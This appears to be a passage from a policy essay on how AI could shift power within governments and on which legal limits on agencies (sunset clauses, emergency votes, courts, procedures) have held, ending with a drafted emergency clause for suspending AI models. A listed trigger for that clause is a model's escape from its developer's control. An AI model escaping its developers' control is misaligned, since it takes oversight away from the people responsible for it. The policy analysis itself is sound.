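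Niu takes three examples from Chinese history. Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest became afraid to contradict him. Under the Tang dynasty, emperors sent urgent military orders through palace eunuchs because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs began as messengers and gained power by deciding which reports the emperor saw first. If a report of famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect his decision.

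The third example began in 1380, when the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to rule alone. No emperor could answer every document, so secretaries attached slips with proposed replies. The emperor could reject a reply with his red brush, but according to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

Niu gives each case a modern counterpart. A model trained on users' approval may tell officials what they want to hear. A search system determines which documents they read, and a drafting tool gives them a finished answer that is easier to accept than to replace.

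Niu's formal model uses words rather than equations to describe a principal, who has the authority to decide, and an agent, who does the work. The principal can reject any draft, but checking one means going back to the original records. Suppose a minister has eight hours a day for 200 drafts and needs one minute to approve a draft or an hour to check it. The minister can check only four a day and still get through the rest. Over 250 working days, the minister would check 1,000 of 50,000 drafts. If 100 of the year's drafts were seriously wrong, the minister would expect to find two of them.

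Niu tested a related claim by comparing a United Nations index of online government services with a database of publicly reported AI failures, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any AI failure there the following year fell by about ten percentage points. This result was only weakly significant. A second test gave a clearer result but used only six of the countries. Better online services had no measurable effect on the rate of recorded failures.

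Niu concedes that the countries with fewer reported failures may simply be safer. The measures are also poorly matched. The index covers government websites and services, while the database includes failures of private products, such as accidents involving self-driving cars. It is hard to see how better government websites would reduce press coverage of those accidents. The statistics therefore add little support to the historical argument.

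Robodebt, an Australian scheme that Niu discusses, is better evidence that automation can hide harm. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their average fortnightly income for the year. A person who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those without pay. The system sent debt notices, and recipients had to prove them wrong. The government abandoned the method after about four years.

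Robodebt used simple arithmetic, however, and people were responsible for much of the concealment. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials' own lawyers had told them the scheme needed new legislation, but the officials left this advice out of the proposal to cabinet. The case shows how an automated process can spread an error while its victims struggle to be heard, but not that software took control from ministers.

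Rozenshtein's and Niu's predictions could both come true in different governments. A president whose trusted staff write the system's instructions and inspect its records might gain control of the bureaucracy, while one who receives only the system's summaries might lose control to a contractor or a small technical office. Ordinary civil servants would lose influence in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems, if people manage to control them, do not build independent power bases as officials do. The person who controls the system's settings might therefore hold the kind of independent power that J. Edgar Hoover once had.

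### Regulators that already use AI

Most documented uses of AI in regulation help officials sort and read information. Rozenshtein reports that FINRA, the private body that polices American brokers, uses software to monitor 600 billion transactions a day, and that the FBI uses algorithms to assess thousands of calls to its tip line. The GAO counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier.

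Some uses are closer to a regulator's main decisions. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration introduced Elsa, an AI assistant that helps staff summarise reports of side effects and review study plans. CNN reported the next month that some employees had found that it made up studies. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The Transportation plan is closest to the role of Niu's Ming secretaries, because it would give officials a finished draft to approve.

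AI already acts without human approval in cyber defence. According to Rozenshtein, automated systems at the federal cybersecurity agency block more than a billion suspicious network connections a year. Blocking a connection is a narrow decision that staff can usually undo, unlike refusing a drug or prosecuting a company. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter predict in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) that AI will "come for the federal workforce" sooner or later. The examples so far are of AI helping that workforce, so a regulator with almost no officials is still a forecast.

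### Dependence, appeals and audits

An agency that uses AI to govern may come to depend on the companies that make the AI. This is particularly awkward for an AI regulator, which would be using the products of firms it supervises. Developers know more about their unreleased models than the regulator does, and they control much of the computing power needed to test them. If the federal testing centre spent its whole $10 million budget on renting advanced chips at $2 an hour, it could keep about 570 running all year, while leading developers train models on clusters of more than 100,000. This dependence limits what an AI authority can do to developers, but it makes it easier for them to capture the authority.

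Citizens can use AI too. Amodei proposes that any person or organisation facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that action. He suggests building this into the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, or into the constitutional rights to a fair process and to a lawyer. The Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer covers only criminal prosecutions, so someone fighting a benefits decision would need one of the other routes.

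Equal access to a model would not give both sides the same evidence. A company challenging a secret test result could have an excellent AI lawyer but no evidence for it to examine. Amodei also leaves open who would pay, and his company would have more customers if governments paid. But even imperfect help could make careless decisions expensive for an agency. Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions a year, people appeal 1% of them, and an official spends three hours on each appeal. The agency needs 15 officials. If free AI help raised the appeal rate to 10%, it would need 150. The agency could hire them or make fewer doubtful decisions. It could also let software judge the appeals, in which case no human might ever review a person's complaint.

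AI can also make officials easier to audit. An inspector can run a model on the same file repeatedly, changing only the applicant's nationality, whereas an official asked to decide a case again would remember the first decision. This test might have exposed a Dutch system that used nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefits and helped push thousands of innocent families into debt. For systems that select documents, Niu would require a record of what the software left out and why. A reviewer could then see whether it regularly excluded evidence in the applicant's favour.

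These audits work only if the auditor has access to the system and is not appointed by the agency. In 2019, outside researchers found that a widely used American health algorithm gave too little priority to sick Black patients because it treated past spending as a measure of need. But software that searches officials' messages for bribes can also search them for disloyalty, so the effect of such monitoring depends largely on whether the results go to an independent inspector or to the president's office.

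### Speed and emergency powers

AI also shortens the time officials have to act. In Rozenshtein's hypothetical scenario, a foreign AI probes the American electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning. Within a second, an American military system selects a counterattack under authority officials gave it in advance. Three minutes after the first probe, the system has disabled part of the other country's air defences. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, and the president hears about it at breakfast. The president here has lost control along with Congress, which fits Niu's account better than Rozenshtein's own claim about presidential power.

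Fast attacks are a good reason for some emergency powers, because no legislature can meet in three minutes. Ordinary legislation also moves more slowly than AI development. Amodei thinks the first government measures of 2026 were at least a year behind the technology. Officials who cannot get a new law in time will rely more on powers they can use immediately.

Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers were tolerable partly because emergencies were rare and temporary. Suppose an emergency power lapses after one year. If an emergency comes every five years, the power is in force for a fifth of the time. If AI brings a new emergency every six months, and each one restarts the one-year period, the power never lapses. A sunset clause would then need a limit on renewals as well as an end date.

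Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether each emergency is real. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls it a "double black box" when national security agencies that outsiders cannot inspect use AI systems that even their designers cannot fully explain. The classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 could create a similar difficulty for AI regulation. If Congress later let officials suspend a model because of a secret test, a judge would need to see the test and the result, and have an expert with security clearance explain them. Most such experts work for the government or the developers, so even a judge with full access might struggle to find an independent one before officials renewed the suspension.

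## Which legal limits on agencies have held

Officials face no real limit if they can renew a suspension before a judge has understood it, even if the statute sets one. Legislators have tried to prevent this with expiry dates, votes on emergencies, court review and procedural rules. All of these have been used long enough that there is a record of what happened when a government wanted to get past them.

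### Expiry dates

The USA PATRIOT Act gave American investigators wider surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. Congress kept an expiry date on the other two and on a related power from 2004. These three powers let investigators demand any record relevant to an investigation, follow a suspect from phone to phone, and watch a suspected foreign terrorist who had no known link to a group.

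Congress extended the three powers nine times between 2005 and 2019, and all but two of the extensions changed only the expiration date. In 2006 Congress also required a senior FBI official to approve demands for library or medical records, and ordered an audit of how the FBI used the power. In 2015 the powers lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them and ended the bulk collection that Edward Snowden had exposed.

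They lapsed again in March 2020, partly by accident. The Senate passed a 77-day extension, but the House left town without voting on it, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Congress has not restored the powers since. The law on business records reverted to its October 2001 wording, which let investigators demand records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies. But Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, notes an exception for investigations that had already begun, so an inquiry opened in 2019 could keep using the expired powers.

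Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, was a much larger power. It let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, and they incidentally collected some Americans' messages too. The section expired on 12 June 2026. The Senate had voted 47 to 52 against taking up a renewal, and the House then failed to pass a short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. Part of the resistance had little to do with surveillance, since Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, President Trump's choice to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

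Surveillance under Section 702 of FISA continued after the section's repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force remain valid for up to a year, and that companies must still obey them. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, so agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. In November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

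The grace period gives Congress nine months to bargain over safeguards without the fear that surveillance will "go dark" at once. The Brennan Center complained in June that supporters of section 702 were using that claim to press legislators to renew it without reforms. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants Republicans to renew the power before his own party takes control, because he expects a very different version to pass in 2027. In late November the two parties still had no agreement.

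An expiry date can also apply to a whole agency. In Texas, most state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of legislators and members of the public, first reviews whether the state still needs the agency. The commission has reviewed 603 agencies and programmes since 1977, according to its *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The state abolished 42 of them (7%) and consolidated 54 (9%).

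Texas gave up less power than the number of abolished agencies suggests. In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire but moved the lottery to the state's licensing department. An older count by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, found that 41 of 78 dissolved agencies had passed their work to another body. The sunset reviews have had more effect on what agencies do. Since 2001 the legislature has passed 80% of the statutory changes recommended by the Sunset Advisory Commission, and in two recent sessions it ended 68 kinds of licence and permit, including those for guard dog trainers.

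The foundation objects that when an agency needs a bill to survive, interest groups are drawn to the bill and use it to enlarge government. Reviews also require skilled staff. About three dozen American states adopted sunset laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended them by 1990, partly because the reviews took so much time. An AI authority would be expensive to review because the reviewers would need to understand its tests. Its best staff might also leave as the expiry date approached, because AI companies could offer them more secure jobs.

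### Votes on emergencies

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, one of them from the Korean War. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* lists three safeguards in the original law. An emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress would consider every six months whether to end it. The two chambers could also end it at any time by passing a resolution that did not need the president's signature.

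The Supreme Court removed the third safeguard in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his US visa. Immigration officials let him remain, but a statute allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such a decision, and the House did so. The Court held that a vote that changes a person's legal rights is lawmaking. Under the Constitution, a bill must pass both chambers and go to the president, who can veto it, so the House could not act alone. The same reasoning applied to the National Emergencies Act, because its resolutions never went to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require an ordinary joint resolution, which the president can veto.

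The change raised the number of votes Congress needs to end an emergency. With every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could do so under the original law. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators can keep an emergency going if the president wants it to continue. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

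By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). It ended the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it. The six-monthly reviews stopped almost immediately. A Senate committee under Frank Church held two in 1980, and the research service found no record of another until 2005 or later.

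The House has also avoided votes by changing its own rules. The Act gives committees 15 calendar days to report on a resolution. In 2025 the House adopted rules under which a day "shall not constitute a calendar day" for this purpose, so the deadline for a vote on Trump's tariffs could not arrive, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*. The House did vote 219 to 211 in February 2026 to end the emergency behind his tariffs on Canada, according to USQuery's *HJRES-72*, but that was 68 votes short of the number needed to override a veto.

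Several legislators want emergencies to end by default instead of continuing. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a bill under which an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Members were still drafting a version in June 2026. The approach complies with *Chadha* because Congress would extend an emergency by passing an ordinary law. Stopping the clock would not help the president, since an emergency would end if the House did nothing.

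The pandemic tested such rules in American states and in Europe. In Michigan, a 1976 law required the legislature's consent to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. When legislators refused to extend the COVID-19 emergency in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit. The state supreme court ruled against her in October, and within days her health department reissued many of the same restrictions under another statute. In Wisconsin, where an emergency can last at most 60 days without the legislature's consent, Governor Tony Evers kept declaring new emergencies. The state supreme court stopped him in March 2021, eight months after he declared the second.

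In Britain, the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act. In September 2020 it voted to keep them by 330 to 24. But ministers imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, which lets urgent rules take effect before Parliament votes. In France, parliament repeatedly extended the health emergency and let the last special powers expire at the end of July 2022.

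Rules that end emergency powers unless the legislature votes to extend them worked better than the American federal rule, though courts took months to enforce them. They worked best where a party other than the governor's controlled the legislature, as in Michigan and Wisconsin. A required vote does little to restrain a leader whose party will always vote yes. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament, where Viktor Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority, gave his government emergency powers with no end date.

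### Courts and narrow mandates

In *Chevron* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court required judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), after herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's expertise.

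The change matters most for vague mandates. If an AI authority decided that "catastrophic threat" covered political disinformation, a judge who thought this a poor reading could once have upheld it anyway, but would now have to reject it. But *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give an agency discretion explicitly. A statute that covered any threat "the authority considers catastrophic" would hand much of the decision back to officials. Judges also still defer to agencies on many questions of fact, such as whether a test was sound.

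The major questions doctrine also limits agencies by barring courts from assuming that Congress gave away a power of great economic or political importance unless the statute clearly grants it. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to block President Biden's cancellation of student debt in 2023. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has "no exception" for emergency statutes, as quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (2026).

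Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough, so how the doctrine applies to emergency powers is less settled than Roberts's sentence suggests. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) discusses the split. The case is still the clearest recent example of a limit that held against a president. Nine days earlier, the House had passed only a measure that he could have vetoed. But by the time of the ruling, importers had been paying some of the tariffs for about a year.

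Research on ordinary cases suggests that courts both restrain and slow agencies. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker (2017) studied more than 1,500 appeals court reviews, from 2003 to 2013, of how agencies had interpreted statutes. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and 39% when judges decided the question afresh. Judges may have preferred *Chevron* when they already agreed with the agency, so *Loper Bright* will probably lower agencies' success rate by less than that gap.

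Losing in court does not always change what an agency does. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in 1990 that when courts sent a decision back to an agency, the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of cases. In the rest, the main effect was delay. Agencies can also turn to work that judges are less likely to disturb. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described in 1990 how the American car safety agency, after losing in court, wrote fewer safety standards and ordered more recalls. Recalls fix faulty parts but do little to make future cars safer. However, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee (2012) found little evidence, over decades of federal rule-making, that procedures and lawsuits had seriously slowed it.

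A specialised court may be too forgiving, because a court that hears mainly from the government, in secret, has little outside support when it wants to refuse. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected that intelligence analysts were using search filters to read Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. But it still approved another year of section 702 surveillance, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The government had still not published the ruling in the autumn, although its own deadline for reviewing it had passed in September.

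### Procedures and separated functions

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in a 1987 article that procedures can control an agency even when no legislator is watching. If officials must announce a rule before adopting it, the people it would hurt can complain to legislators in time to stop it. Legislators can also decide in advance which side will have the advantage by assigning the burden of proof. An inconclusive test keeps a model off the market if the developer must prove that it is safe, but lets the developer sell it if the authority must prove that it is dangerous.

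Later studies gave the theory mixed support. Steven Balla (1998) examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays doctors. He found little sign that the comment process made the agency favour the doctors Congress had meant to help. In 2006 Yackee and Yackee studied 40 federal rules and found that agencies changed them more in response to comments from businesses than to those from other groups. A duty to consider comments can therefore help an industry capture its regulator, especially in AI, where the companies can afford to submit the most detailed comments.

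American agencies can also adopt a rule without advance notice if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. The GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules without such notice over the previous eight years, most often citing good cause.

Separation of functions is meant to stop an official from acting as both prosecutor and judge. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 bars staff who investigate a case from helping to decide it, but exempts the heads of the agency. Members of the Federal Trade Commission can therefore vote to bring a case and later judge it on appeal. In 2015, Commissioner Joshua Wright complained that for nearly twenty years the commission had found a violation in every such appeal, even when its own administrative judge had ruled for the company.

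The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2015 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) won 90% of contested cases before its own judges and 69% in ordinary courts. A high success rate may only mean that an agency brings strong cases, and Urska Velikonja (2017) compared similar cases and found no robust evidence that the SEC's judges were biased. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks a fine. An AI authority that wants to fine a developer for deceiving the public might also have to go to court.

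Separating investigation from judgment leaves the officials who judge a case with fewer experts to advise them. If only eight people at an AI authority understand a certain kind of test, and five of them investigated the developer, at most three can advise those officials.

### An emergency clause, drafted twice

A statute granting the emergency power that Sunstein suggested might read, "The Authority may issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats from AI." The word "or" makes the power very broad, because the Authority could act against a minor harm that is about to happen as well as a terrible one that might happen in thirty years.

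A narrower clause could read as follows.

1. The Authority may order a developer to suspend a model if the evidence shows a substantial risk that, within 60 days, the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a biological or chemical weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control.
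2. The order takes effect at once and ends after 30 days.
3. The Authority must publish its reasons within three days. It may withhold details that would help someone cause the harm, but it must give them to the court and to the developer's security-cleared lawyers.
4. If the developer challenges the order, a court must decide within ten days whether the evidence satisfies paragraph 1.
5. Only a new law can extend the order. The Authority may not issue another order about the same danger, and no official may use a different power to block the model for the same reason.

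The last paragraph draws on Wisconsin, where the governor declared new emergencies, and Michigan, where the governor relied on an older law. The end date in paragraph 2 applies to the order itself, so an order cannot stay in force after its legal basis expires the way the section 702 orders did.

Suppose officials confirm that a model can help users evade the checks DNA suppliers use to stop people buying parts of a dangerous virus. Either clause lets the Authority suspend the model within hours, and the developer needs 45 days to fix it. Under the broad clause, the suspension lasts until the repair is finished. Under the narrow clause, it ends after 30 days unless Congress extends it. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance Congress fails to do so, that the developer would then put the model back on sale, and that each day of sale carries a 0.1% chance of disaster. The 15 days before the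 repair is finished would then add about 0.3 percentage points of risk. A 20% chance of failure is plausible, since Congress let section 702 lapse partly because of a quarrel over a nomination.

The list in paragraph 1 can also leave out a serious danger. In the invented country, a model helped criminals shut down a payment network for a weekend. If the main cost of that cyberattack was lost business, it might not count as $1 billion in property damage. The Authority would then have no emergency power to prevent another one.

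Suppose the Authority's staff set up a test incorrectly, and the Authority suspends a model that earns $10 million a day as a result. Under the broad clause, officials don't have to give reasons, and if the developer needs six months to win in court, it loses $1.8 billion. Under the narrow clause, outside researchers can read the published reasons on the third day and may spot the mistake. If the developer sues that day and the court takes its full ten days, the developer loses $130 million. If the court wrongly upholds the order, it still ends after 30 days, and the loss is $300 million.

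A president wants to punish a developer whose chief executive has criticised him. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, he can dismiss the head of the Authority and appoint someone who will help. Under the broad clause, the new head can call the company's model a catastrophic threat to elections and leave the order in force. Under the narrow clause, the head must claim a listed danger and persuade a judge within about two weeks. A dishonest official could still invent a secret cyber risk, and 30 days off the market just before an election might be all the president wanted. If his party controls both chambers, it could extend the order.

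He could also misuse the narrow clause by doing nothing, because none of the five limits forces officials to act. If a company he favours released a dangerous model, the Authority might never issue an order, and he could veto any extension of an existing one.

| Limit | Main cost | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Named list of risks | No emergency power over a danger that legislators failed to foresee | Describing an unlisted danger as a cyber risk |
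| 30-day limit | The order may end before the developer has fixed the model | Issuing a slightly different order on day 31 |
| Published reasons | Technical staff must explain the danger while they are still trying to contain it | Withholding nearly everything as too dangerous to publish |
| Court decision within ten days | A judge who misunderstands the tests may release a dangerous model | Relying on secret evidence that few outside experts can assess |
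| Lapse without a vote | Legislators can demand unrelated favours in return for an extension | Using another power, such as export controls, until a court objects |

A 60-day limit would cover the 45-day repair, but it would double the potential cost of a false alarm that the court failed to catch, from $300 million to $600 million. It would also give a hostile president twice as long. Congress could instead let the court grant one 30-day extension if the developer had not finished the repair. The Authority would then have to convince a judge twice, and keeping the model off the market would not require a vote in Congress. But public safety would depend more on a judge who had ten days to learn how the tests work.
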